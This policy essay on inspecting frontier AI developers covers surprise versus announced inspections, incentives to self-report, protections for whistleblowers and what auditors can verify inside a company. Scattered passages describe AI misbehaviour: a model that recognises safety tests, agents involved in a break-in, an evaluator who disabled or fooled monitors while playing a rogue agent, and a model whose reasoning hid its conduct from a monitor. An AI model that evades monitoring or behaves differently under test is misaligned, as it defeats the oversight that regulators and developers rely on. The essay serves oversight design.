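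Since 1 July 2023, Australia has required its public and private hospitals to accept short-notice assessments, with as little as 48 hours' warning. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals make scheduled visits unreliable by putting their most compliant staff on duty that day, distracting assessors from weak areas and arranging the timetable so that assessors never see some wards.

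The evidence behind the Australian change is thin. In an earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, more organisations would have failed the short-notice assessment than had failed their previous one. Scanlan and colleagues found no study of how short-notice assessment affects hospitals' safety culture and have begun one. Their study probably won't settle the matter, because it covers only two hospitals in a single health service, from 12 months before the first short-notice visit to six months after, and has no comparison group.

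### Surprise inspections in India

The strongest evidence for surprise inspections comes from drug factories in India, though it is also the least scientific. The FDA usually inspects American plants unannounced but gave foreign ones weeks or months of notice. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported testimony to Congress that the notice could be as long as 12 weeks. Eban (2019), a journalist, describes what happened when the FDA's India office tried inspecting without notice.

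The first target, in January 2014, was a plant in northern India owned by Ranbaxy, then the country's largest drug company. The inspectors were due on a Monday. An FDA official feared that the date had leaked, so he booked flights outside the agency's travel system and moved the visit to Sunday morning. In the laboratory, the inspectors found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and test records in preparation for Monday. A notebook on one desk listed the documents the workers still had to forge.

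At another plant, inspectors found perfect records of sterility tests that nobody had run, because the samples didn't exist. One FDA investigator told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building," meaning that plants could change a great deal with only a few days' notice of an inspection.

Keeping the inspections secret took a lot of organising. Hotel staff had been passing on inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared the news in a WhatsApp group. Information had also leaked from the FDA's own India office, so programme staff booked travel through the US embassy. An AI regulator would have to worry about similar leaks, since its staff would come from a small community in which many people have worked together.

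Eban reports that the share of inspections with the most serious finding rose by almost 60% under the programme. The programme had no comparison group, and the FDA also had reason to look harder at Indian factories after Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 to faking data. The FDA ended the programme in July 2015 without explanation and later went back to giving notice of routine inspections.

Singh's *Indian pharma sector's regulatory violation instances fell 11% in '24* reports figures from the Indian industry's association showing that the share of Indian inspections with the most serious finding fell from 23% in 2014 to 11% in 2024. Such figures are hard to interpret. The industry may have improved, as the article suggests, or factories may just have had more time to prepare, because surprise visits began in 2014 but inspections were announced for most of the following decade.

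The FDA is running a proper comparison of short-notice and preannounced inspections. Since March 2022 it has been assigning factories in India and China to visits with at most 72 hours' notice or at least eight weeks' notice, and it aims to make about 250 of each. By May 2024 it had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China. GAO expected the final evaluation to take several more years. In May 2025, before that evaluation was finished, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad.

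The practical problems so far have been modest. Two teams arrived to find another country's inspectors already there, and one factory had gone out of business. Cost is a bigger concern. For safety, the FDA sends two people on each unannounced visit, whereas it used to send one on most foreign trips. The agency is also short of inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024, it hired 105 for its general pool and lost 105, and frequent travel was among the reasons people gave for leaving.

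### The air on unmonitored days

Air pollution monitoring in the United States is a much larger test of what people do when they know the inspection date. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure fine particles only one day in six, and it publishes each year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

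Near these sites, the satellites detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The schedule is the likely cause, because the gap disappeared when a monitor was retired and there was no gap around sites that measured every day. People reduced pollution when their county was at most risk of exceeding the legal limit. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to that limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good.

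The penalties fall on whole counties, and local governments seem to have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely on monitored days than on unmonitored days to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less. Areas with many makers of wood products also tended to have large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Such factories often run below full capacity, which probably makes it easy for them to slow down for a day.

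The finding matters because polluters and officials adjusted their behavior to the exact day, as the theory of fixed inspection dates would predict. The average effect was small for most of the period, so the finding does not show that everybody cheats between inspections.

Measuring every day is less expensive than one might expect. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured one day in six and $41,000 if it measured every day, so six times the coverage cost only about twice as much. For AI, the added cost should be proportionally smaller, because a developer that logs agents' actions on one day can log them every day for little more than the price of storage.

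### How quickly a fault can be hidden

Advance notice undermines an inspection only if the organization gains by hiding a fault and can hide it before the inspectors arrive. The Danish hospitals had little to gain from hiding faults. The Indian factories could lose access to the American market, and they could forge many forms in a weekend. Counties near the pollution limit had a strong incentive and needed to keep pollution low for only a day.

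Some faults can be hidden so quickly that a surprise inspection would not reveal them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. A surprise test would have made no difference because the software needed no advance warning, so regulators had to measure emissions on the road.

The table applies this to AI. The times for developers are guesses:

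| Time needed to hide the fault | In other industries | At an AI developer | Does surprise help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | A car recognises an emissions test | A model recognises a safety test | No |
| **Minutes or hours** | A factory slows down for the day | Staff restrict what agents can do, or switch a monitor back on | Yes, if inspectors get access at once |
| **Days** | Workers backdate missing records | Staff delete or rewrite awkward records | Yes |
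| **Months** | A hospital retrains its staff | Managers build a team that handles alerts well | Very little |

The second row is demanding because, for faults of this kind, the delay between arrival and access matters as much as the notice before arrival. If inspectors reach a developer's front desk at nine and get their logins at four, the company has had seven hours to tidy up, even though the visit was unannounced.

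In the last row, advance notice can even be useful. A hospital that retrains its nurses because inspectors are coming still has better nurses after the inspection, whereas the pollution cuts lasted a day. Similarly, if a developer spends the three months before an audit teaching its staff to share alerts between teams, the audit has done some good before it starts.

### A handful of companies and very rare disasters

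The methods behind these studies would mostly fail on frontier developers because there are too few developers. If the whole industry had four serious incidents a year and inspections reduced that by 9%, the figure for American workplaces, there would be about one fewer incident every three years, while chance alone would move the yearly count up or down by about two. A regulator would need more than 200 years of data from before the inspections began, and as many from afterwards, to be reasonably sure it was seeing an effect. If inspections halved the number of incidents, about six years of data from before and six from after would be enough, but the technology would have changed completely in the meantime.

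A regulator could learn faster by comparing test programmes rather than companies, since large developers each have many programmes. It could choose at random which ones to inspect, as OSHA's software chose workplaces, and after a year or two compare containment faults in the inspected programmes with those in the rest. Programmes at one company share staff and tools, so inspecting one might improve the others and make the effect of inspection look smaller than it is.

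The rarity of disasters is a harder problem to solve. Injuries and smoke are common, so regulators can count them, rank companies by them and see whether the count falls. None of these studies measured an effect on rare catastrophes. Explosions may have quite different causes from everyday injuries, so a 9% reduction in those injuries is weak evidence that inspectors would have stopped an explosion. An AI regulator that ranked developers by their near misses would have to assume that near misses have the same causes as the disasters it wants to prevent.

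The Gujarat board could also rely on track records, because a factory with old equipment that polluted heavily last year will probably do so again this year. Track records are a weaker guide to AI developers, whose models change within months, so recent signals would matter more. Unless those signals are good, targeting would probably have less than the threefold advantage for AI that it had in Gujarat.

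### Digital evidence

Digital records can make surprise more or less valuable. Someone can delete a log in seconds, much faster than the workers at the Ranbaxy plant could backdate a form. But computers can also automatically copy a log to an outside party as they write it. If the copies are complete, an inspector can give a month's notice and still read the original entries.

Forgery may be getting easier. Eban attributes the Indian factories' success partly to cheap labour, which let them produce any document an inspector might want to see. An AI developer can do this even more cheaply, using agents that write thousands of plausible records overnight. The forged records would still have to agree with those held elsewhere, such as a cloud provider's bills or the logs of a company that an agent had broken into. Inspectors who collect these outside records before announcing themselves would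 be much harder to fool.

Missing records can also be informative. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether American pollution monitors tended to stop working when officials forecast bad air. At one monitor in Jersey City, the sampling rate was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

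An AI regulator could run the same check without visiting the developer. It would need the times of the gaps in the developer's logs and of the riskiest tests. Gaps that fell at random would suggest ordinary software faults, while gaps that repeatedly coincided with hacking tests would be a good reason to visit. The cause could still be innocent, since a demanding test might overload the logging system, and inspectors could start by asking about that.

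## Whether triggered inspections discourage people from reporting

Most warning signals that could trigger an inspection of an AI developer depend on someone deciding to report a problem, such as a company reporting its own accident or an engineer reporting the company. If an inspection follows, the company has a reason to report less next time, and its managers have a reason to find out which employee reported it. An agency that inspects after every report could therefore receive fewer reports.

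Companies and employees need different remedies. A company weighs the consequences of reporting against the consequences of being caught, so an agency can change the company's decision by changing the penalties. An employee mostly fears being identified, and a lower fine for the employer doesn't reduce that fear.

### When it pays a company to report itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes when a violator will report itself. Suppose a company faces a $50 million fine if a concealed violation is discovered, and the chance of discovery is 20%. Concealment costs the company $10 million on average. If the fine for a self-reported violation is slightly below $10 million, reporting is cheaper. The lower fine gives the company hardly any more reason to break the rules, because a violation still costs it almost $10 million.

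Self-reporting also saves the agency work. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies are in violation. To keep the chance of discovery at 20%, the agency would normally make 20 inspections. If the 30 violators report themselves, it has to inspect only a fifth of the other 70, or 14. The same argument applies to accidents, where a company takes precautions and reports when they fail.

But in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the agency never examines a company that has reported. A triggered inspection does exactly that. Suppose every report brings an inspection, which costs the company $8 million in disruption and in fines for other faults that the inspectors come across:

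- **Reporting** costs the reduced fine plus $8 million.
- **Concealing** brings a 20% chance of paying $58 million, which averages $11.6 million.

The company now gains from reporting only if the reduced fine is below $3.6 million. If the inspection cost the company more than $12.5 million, even a complete amnesty wouldn't make reporting worthwhile.

The agency could limit the inspection to the reported incident, which would reduce the $8 million. It could also inspect more of the companies that report nothing. If their chance of an inspection rose to 50%, concealment would cost $29 million on average, and reporting would be cheaper with any fine below $21 million. So random inspections can reverse much of the drop in reporting that triggered inspections cause.

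Low maximum fines make the problem worse. California's maximum is $1 million. If an inspection costs a company another $1 million in staff time and concealment has a 20% chance of being discovered, concealment costs $400,000 on average, while reporting costs at least $1 million. A company that cared only about money would keep quiet. Under the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover of $10 billion would risk a $300 million fine, so reporting would be much cheaper.

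Companies care about their reputations as well. The Australian Prime Minister publicly rebuked OpenAI largely for the delay in reporting the Medicare breach, which is the right thing to punish. Another developer might still conclude that staying silent would have done less harm to OpenAI's reputation.

The model also assumes that violators know what they have done. Anthropic learned of its three incidents only by searching the records of its old test runs, and a company that expects harsh treatment may prefer not to search. An agency could require such searches and treat a fault more gently if the company finds it than if an inspector does.

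### Near misses in aviation

American aviation separates the people who collect safety reports from the people who punish violations. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes and enforces the flying rules, agreed with the space agency NASA to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, where retired members of the same professions read them.

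A pilot who reports promptly can also avoid a penalty. According to NASA, the report has to arrive within 10 days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have been found guilty of another one in the previous five years. The arrangement doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names included.

People file about 60,000 reports a year through the system, most of them unconnected with any violation (General Aviation News, 2012). It is harder to establish whether the reports make flying safer. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a GAO finding that, as late as 2004, the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate the system.

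The waiver protects individuals, but the FAA also tried something similar for whole airlines. It offered not to fine them if they disclosed safety problems and corrected them in a way the agency approved. The full title of GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1992) describes progress with the programme as "limited".

For AI, a near miss might be an agent that reaches the internet during a sealed test and does no harm. The engineer who misconfigured the test would be more willing to admit it to a body that can't punish anyone. But if that body keeps the company's name from inspectors, the report can't trigger an inspection. A confidential report of what OpenAI's team saw in late May 2026 would not have led to an inspection of the company before the July break-in.

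One compromise would be a graded system in which a single near miss leads only to written questions, and a company that answers them honestly faces no penalty. A confidential body could still warn every developer when several report the same fault.

### Do companies that report themselves behave better?

If companies that self-report are the careful ones, an agency can safely inspect them less and spend its time elsewhere. The best evidence comes from the Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1995 the EPA has reduced or waived penalties for plants that promptly disclose a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Nearly 3,500 plants and other facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

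*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and polluted less. This improvement suggests that regulators were right to shift their attention away from these firms.

An earlier working paper is less encouraging. Toffel and Short (2008) found strong evidence of improvement among plants that already had clean records, and none among plants with poor ones. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, because they gave what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday" only to the plants with clean records. Frontier developers have short records, so an AI regulator would struggle to tell which of them had earned one.

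Companies may also choose to disclose mainly minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that more than 90% of the violations disclosed under the EPA's policy concerned reporting and record-keeping. Some of these disclosures may have been meant to keep inspectors away from larger problems. An AI developer could likewise look conscientious by steadily reporting trivial incidents.

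Leniency adds to this difficulty. Toffel and Short point out that a signal separates good firms from bad ones only if the bad ones would lose too much by sending it. A generous amnesty will produce more reports, but each will be weaker evidence that the company is careful.

In their 2007 draft, Toffel and Short reviewed earlier studies and found that plants are more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution. Companies report their own violations when they think they are about to be caught. Inspections in general therefore encourage reporting, but sending inspectors specifically to those who report discourages it. An EPA official told the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on companies that took part.

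### Why inspectors must sometimes come without a report

The inspectors' arrival can reveal to a developer that an employee has reported it. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses a case in which a manager is breaking the rules, an employee knows about it, and the manager threatens to punish the employee if an authority intervenes.

An authority that responds too readily to reports stops receiving them when managers threaten to punish employees who report. If inspectors come only after reports, employees know that they will be identified and punished if they speak and are safe if they stay silent. Nobody reports, so no inspectors come. The manager loses nothing by making the threat because he never has to carry it out.

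The remedy is for inspectors sometimes to come when nobody has reported anything. Suppose an employee reports in 10% of periods and 80% of the reports lead to an inspection, which makes eight inspections in every 100 periods. The agency also inspects in some of the 90 periods without a report:

| Chance of an inspection when nobody has reported | Inspections per 100 periods | Share of inspections that follow a report |
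|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 8 | 100% |
| **5%** | 12.5 | 64% |
| **10%** | 17 | 47% |
| **20%** | 26 | 31% |

In the last row, a manager who punished the employee after every inspection would be wrong about what caused the inspection 69% of the time. Staying silent also protects the employee less, since a silent employee now has a 20% chance of the same punishment. The threat used to cost the manager nothing, but now the manager has to keep carrying it out, and dismissing good engineers is expensive.

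The cover also burdens the agency, which makes more than three times as many inspections as in the first row. But an agency that already had a 25% chance of visiting each developer every quarter, for deterrence, would provide this cover without any extra inspections.

The agency gains only a little by ignoring a fifth of the reports, and one of those could concern a catastrophic fault. If it followed up every report, the share of inspections that follow one would rise from 31% to 36%. A period without an inspection would then prove that nobody had reported, so a manager could reward the staff whenever no inspection took place. For serious allegations about AI, following up every report is probably worth that drawback.

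More reporting can make informants easier to identify, because a larger share of inspections then follows a report. If employees felt safe enough to report in 30% of periods, that share would reach 63%, and the agency would need more unprompted visits to keep its informants hidden.

All of this fails if inspectors behave differently after a tip. If they skip four test programmes and ask for the logs of the fifth, the manager can infer that someone reported a problem with that programme. Inspectors with a tip would have to look at several programmes in the same order as on any other visit. They also need the legal power to visit when they don't suspect wrongdoing, which the EU's new right of entry may not give them.

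### How much people reveal when they have cover

The idea has worked well in a real workplace. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, asking whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, chosen by lottery, the system recorded a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. If a list of complainants leaked, anyone on it could plausibly say that the system had generated their complaint.

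Researchers can still recover the true rate. If the computer turns 20% of all answers into "yes" and 6% of workers would have said "yes" themselves, the recorded share is 20% plus 6% of the remaining 80%, or 24.8%. Anyone who knows the 20% can calculate the 6% from the recorded share, without knowing which individuals actually answered "yes".

When asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% reported sexual harassment and 9.9% reported threats. With the cover, reporting rates rose by 290%, 271% and 45% respectively. Direct questions therefore revealed only about a quarter of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under cover. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the names of workers' teams made a significant difference.

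*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which this method also worked better than asking directly, although false accusations slightly but persistently distorted the estimates. A rival method asks people to randomise their own answers, for example by rolling a die. It worked better than theory predicted. In theory it should achieve nothing, because a frightened person can ignore the die and say "no".

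These studies are about survey answers, whereas a whistleblower has to come forward alone. But a regulator could run the survey itself. It could phone a developer's staff every few months and ask whether they had seen anyone override a safety alert. One recorded "yes" would prove nothing, so it couldn't justify an inspection, but a much higher rate of "yes" answers at one company than at the others could. The method needs many respondents, so it would reveal little about a secret project with six people on it.

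Boudreau and colleagues also found that a harassment victim was usually the only one on their team. In teams with at least one victim of physical harassment, the chance of a second was only 14%. An agency that waits for a second witness before it acts would miss most such cases. Engineers who watch the same alerts are less isolated than harassment victims, so a failed safeguard is more likely to have a second witness, though that person may not report it.

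### Laws for AI whistleblowers

Employees have good reason to fear reprisals. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that American employers threaten workers with dismissal to stop them from reporting sexual harassment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the suppression of whistleblowers among the failings of leading AI companies. They consider whistleblower programmes one of the few ways governments could immediately check compliance. How well such programmes work, however, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

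In June 2025 an expert group convened by California's governor named whistleblower protection as a key source of transparency, in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). California's SB 53 followed that year. The EU extended its general whistleblower directive to the AI Act, and two bills in Congress deal with the subject very differently:

| | SB 53 (California) | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
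|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Employees who assess or manage serious risks | Current and former staff, and contractors | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Nobody |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a danger the company has failed to deal with appropriately | Any critical safety incident, but at their own risk |
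| **Where they may report it** | The attorney general, federal authorities or inside the company | Inside the company, or to the authorities | A supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress | The Commerce Department |
| **Staff of outside evaluators** | No | Generally yes | No | No |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, as CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California’s TFAIA* explains. An internal report can get a problem fixed quickly, but it reaches an inspector only if the company passes it on.

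The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer more generous remedies. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, plus interest. They would have to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision. A confidentiality agreement couldn't block a protected report.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The most serious is that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had failed to "appropriately respond" to it. An OpenAI engineer who had warned outsiders after the outage of 4 July 2026 would have had to argue that the company's repairs were inadequate, at a time when few people understood what had happened.

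The bill also covers only violations of federal law, although the main American rules for frontier developers are state laws. It doesn't cover people who work for outside evaluators, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer they examine. A narrow definition of who is covered can exclude many whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies, but Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

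Two other gaps are specific to this industry. Senior AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares, and the courts haven't settled whether dismissed employees can recover shares they were promised but had not yet received. An employee on a work visa who is dismissed may also lose the right to stay in the country.

The FRONTIER bill does not protect employees from dismissal if they use its confidential reporting channel. A Californian employee could probably still rely on the state's older law, which covers reports of federal violations. Someone at a data centre in a state without such a law might have no protection. Since the bill already creates a channel for reports, leaving out the protection looks like a mistake that Congress could easily fix.

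Legal protection for employees who report can conflict with cover, which hides whether an inspection followed a report. To win a case, an employee normally has to show that the employer acted because of the report. With cover in place, an employer that dismisses someone it suspects of reporting can claim it didn't know about the report. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. With that rule, an agency could use both cover and legal protection.

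### Customers who depend on the developer

A firm that complains to the AI Office about the model it builds on has even less protection than an employee. Uuk warns that the developer could give the firm slower or poorer access to the model, charge it more or end its contract. Any of these could ruin a small company, and the developer could present each as an ordinary business decision.

The Commission's draft rules of March 2026 protected business secrets in detail but did not explicitly mention complainants' names. Uuk asked that those names be confidential by default and that the Commission give written reasons whenever it had to reveal one. That would help a firm whose complaint could have come from hundreds of customers, but it would do little for the only hospital supplier using a model in a particular way, because the developer would know who had complained from the description of the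 problem.

Here too, the agency could protect customers by asking first. If it sent the same questions about a model's failures to a large sample of customers every quarter, answering would no longer single a firm out as a complainer. Once several customers had mentioned a fault, the agency could tell the developer that several had reported it. Firms that can switch to a rival model within days have less to fear and may be the first to answer frankly.

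## What inspectors can verify inside an AI developer

A tip or an incident report may lead inspectors to the right company, but they still have to find out whether the company's account is true. They would mostly check six things: which models exist, what the company used its computing power for, whether it ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring works, whether the model weights are secure, and what happened in an incident. With the right records, an inspector could verify parts of each in days, but other parts can't currently be verified, even with full access.

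### Access to the model, information and time

Most outsiders who have examined an AI developer from the inside were evaluators whom the company had invited. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things that such evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine the first two into three access levels, which apply to tests of a model and not, like the AI Assurance Levels, to audits of a whole company:

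| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | "Black box": evaluators send requests and read the answers | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update |
| **AL2** | "Grey box": evaluators also see some of the model's internal workings and can retrain it on their own data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its tests and how well its filters perform | A big jump in ability |
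| **AL3** | "White box": evaluators see all the internal calculations and can retrain the model however they like | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and transcripts | A release that depends on the result |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there. Evaluators also need time, and Charnock and colleagues write that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The shortage would be worse after an incident, because inspectors can't design tests for a fault until they know what it is.

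The review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow access can be. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions beforehand, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. OpenAI seems to have used that right sparingly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

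More access to a model's internals isn't always what an auditor needs most. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was:

- **Measuring bias.** To estimate how differently a model treated two groups, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing the internals.
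- **Catching a substituted answer.** To detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, seeing the internals was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** With four large language models, the first look inside helped a lot and further looks added little. On kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't met in training, more access did not always help.

A developer that refuses to let an inspector examine its model's internals could therefore offer more queries instead. For some questions that would be a fair exchange, unless the inspector suspected the developer of doctoring the answers. The auditors and most of the audited models in these experiments were tiny, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry over to a frontier model.

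### Which models exist

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An inspector who asked only about OpenAI's products would not have learned that it existed. Some developers now publicly disclose a little about such models. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has notes on unreleased models and discusses one that it calls only "Model 2".

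An inspector would start by comparing the company's own list of models with the records of the servers that run models for staff and agents. The company would need to explain any model that has been answering requests but isn't on the list. With a login and a cooperative engineer, the comparison would take a few days.

The law or the inspector would first have to define "model". A single training run saves many intermediate versions, so a request for every model could produce thousands of files, most of which nobody has ever used. A better request would cover every version that an employee or an agent can use for work, plus any being tested for dangerous abilities.

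An inspector could be fairly sure of finding the models in regular use, because they leave traces in the records of several teams, such as those that grant permissions, write code and pay for computing. A model that six people use on separate machines is much harder to find, and the inspector would depend on interviews and computing records. Interviews need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues point out that they work only if the people involved can't lie convincingly.

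### What the computing power went on

Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check both that the company described its declared work accurately and that it did no undeclared work.

Developers assign chips to jobs with software that records who started each job, when, and on how many chips. To check for undeclared work, inspectors can use the basic method of adding up these jobs and comparing the total with the capacity the company bought or rented. If the two differ a great deal, something is missing from the records.

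Even a small gap in a developer's account of its chip use could hide a large training run. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for 90 days, and its declared jobs account for 92% of the chips' time. Breakdowns and idle machines may explain the other 8%, but in that time, chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is 25 times the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for training a model.

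Inspectors can check a declared job by repeating part of it. If the company says it trained a certain model on certain data, inspectors can take a saved intermediate version of the model, rerun a short stretch of the training, and see whether they arrive at the next saved version. Large computations on many chips rarely produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors need to know how much difference is normal.

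Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify the use of AI chips. Three rely on hardware:

- security features inside the chips, which could record traces of what each chip did
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips, to compare it with the declared work
- sensors, such as power meters, that estimate how hard the chips are working

The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and could start with relatively little preparation. The hardware methods could eventually provide much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around them until engineers have done much more research. They were thinking of rival states. For a company that makes mistakes but isn't trying to deceive anyone, ordinary job records and electricity bills would already let inspectors verify a good deal.

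### Whether the company ran the tests it promised

A developer's safety framework usually lists the tests a model must go through. To check that they took place, an inspector needs the test results, the code used to run the tests, and the record of the decision to release the model. The dates show whether the tests came before the decision, and the code history shows whether anyone changed a test. The inspector should also check which version of the model was tested, since developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release.

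Inspectors can repeat a random sample of the tests. Suppose a company reports 200 results and inspectors repeat 20. If the company misreported 20 of the 200, there is an 89% chance that the sample includes at least one of those. If it misreported only one, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to check whether a company's reporting is generally honest, but it will probably miss a single result the company wanted to hide. To find that result, inspectors should look in the job records for tests that ran but don't appear in any report.

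Judging whether the tests support the company's conclusions is much harder. METR's reviews of several of Anthropic's risk reports show how much that judgment can depend on material the public hasn't seen.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report before publishing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led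 them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld material changed Jurkovic and colleagues' view of the safeguards but not the overall verdict. They acknowledge that their review was light, because they worked from a document and had no access to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

METR had more access when it reviewed the same report's section on the risks of AI systems that automate research. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it received extensive non-public data. METR had earlier found that the February 2026 version of this section didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. This time, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they might already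 have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. An official inspector's public report might be redacted in the same way, but the inspector could at least show the evidence to a judge.

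Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in, thinks people are discussing audits that the science can't yet support. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

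There is good reason to write legal duties as requirements that an inspector can check. For example, an inspector can use network records to check whether a company followed the rule "No agent in a hacking test may have a working internet connection." Experts could argue for years about whether it met a duty to "keep the risk from its agents low."

### Whether the monitoring works

Inspectors can quickly learn from the monitoring system's logs and the staff's incident tickets whether the system was on, what share of the agents' activity it covered, and how long staff took to respond to alerts. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alert of 27 June to the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. An inspector could have read this in the ticket the next day.

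Finding out what the system misses requires a drill, in which someone deliberately misbehaves to see whether an alarm goes off. The METR evaluator who spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March did this by playing a rogue AI agent. METR (2026) reported in June that the evaluator had disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors weren't reading the evaluator's private notes, which would have exposed the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors.

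That conclusion is reassuring only while a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. A model may also deceive itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

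Drills give inspectors a detection rate they can compare across companies. If a monitoring system catches 27 out of 30 staged faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 73% and 98%. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage.

### Whether the weights are secure

In a few days, an inspector could get a list of everyone who can read the model weights, including automated accounts, and ask why each needs access. The inspector could also check whether the company records and limits the data leaving its systems. A leading model's weights are very large files, so an outgoing copy should stand out. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team caught an incident on 28 July by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

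The inspectorate could hire security experts to attempt a break-in, with the company's knowledge, to test how well the defences would stand up to a skilled attacker. A list of permissions doesn't show this, but the test would take weeks or months to arrange and carry out safely.

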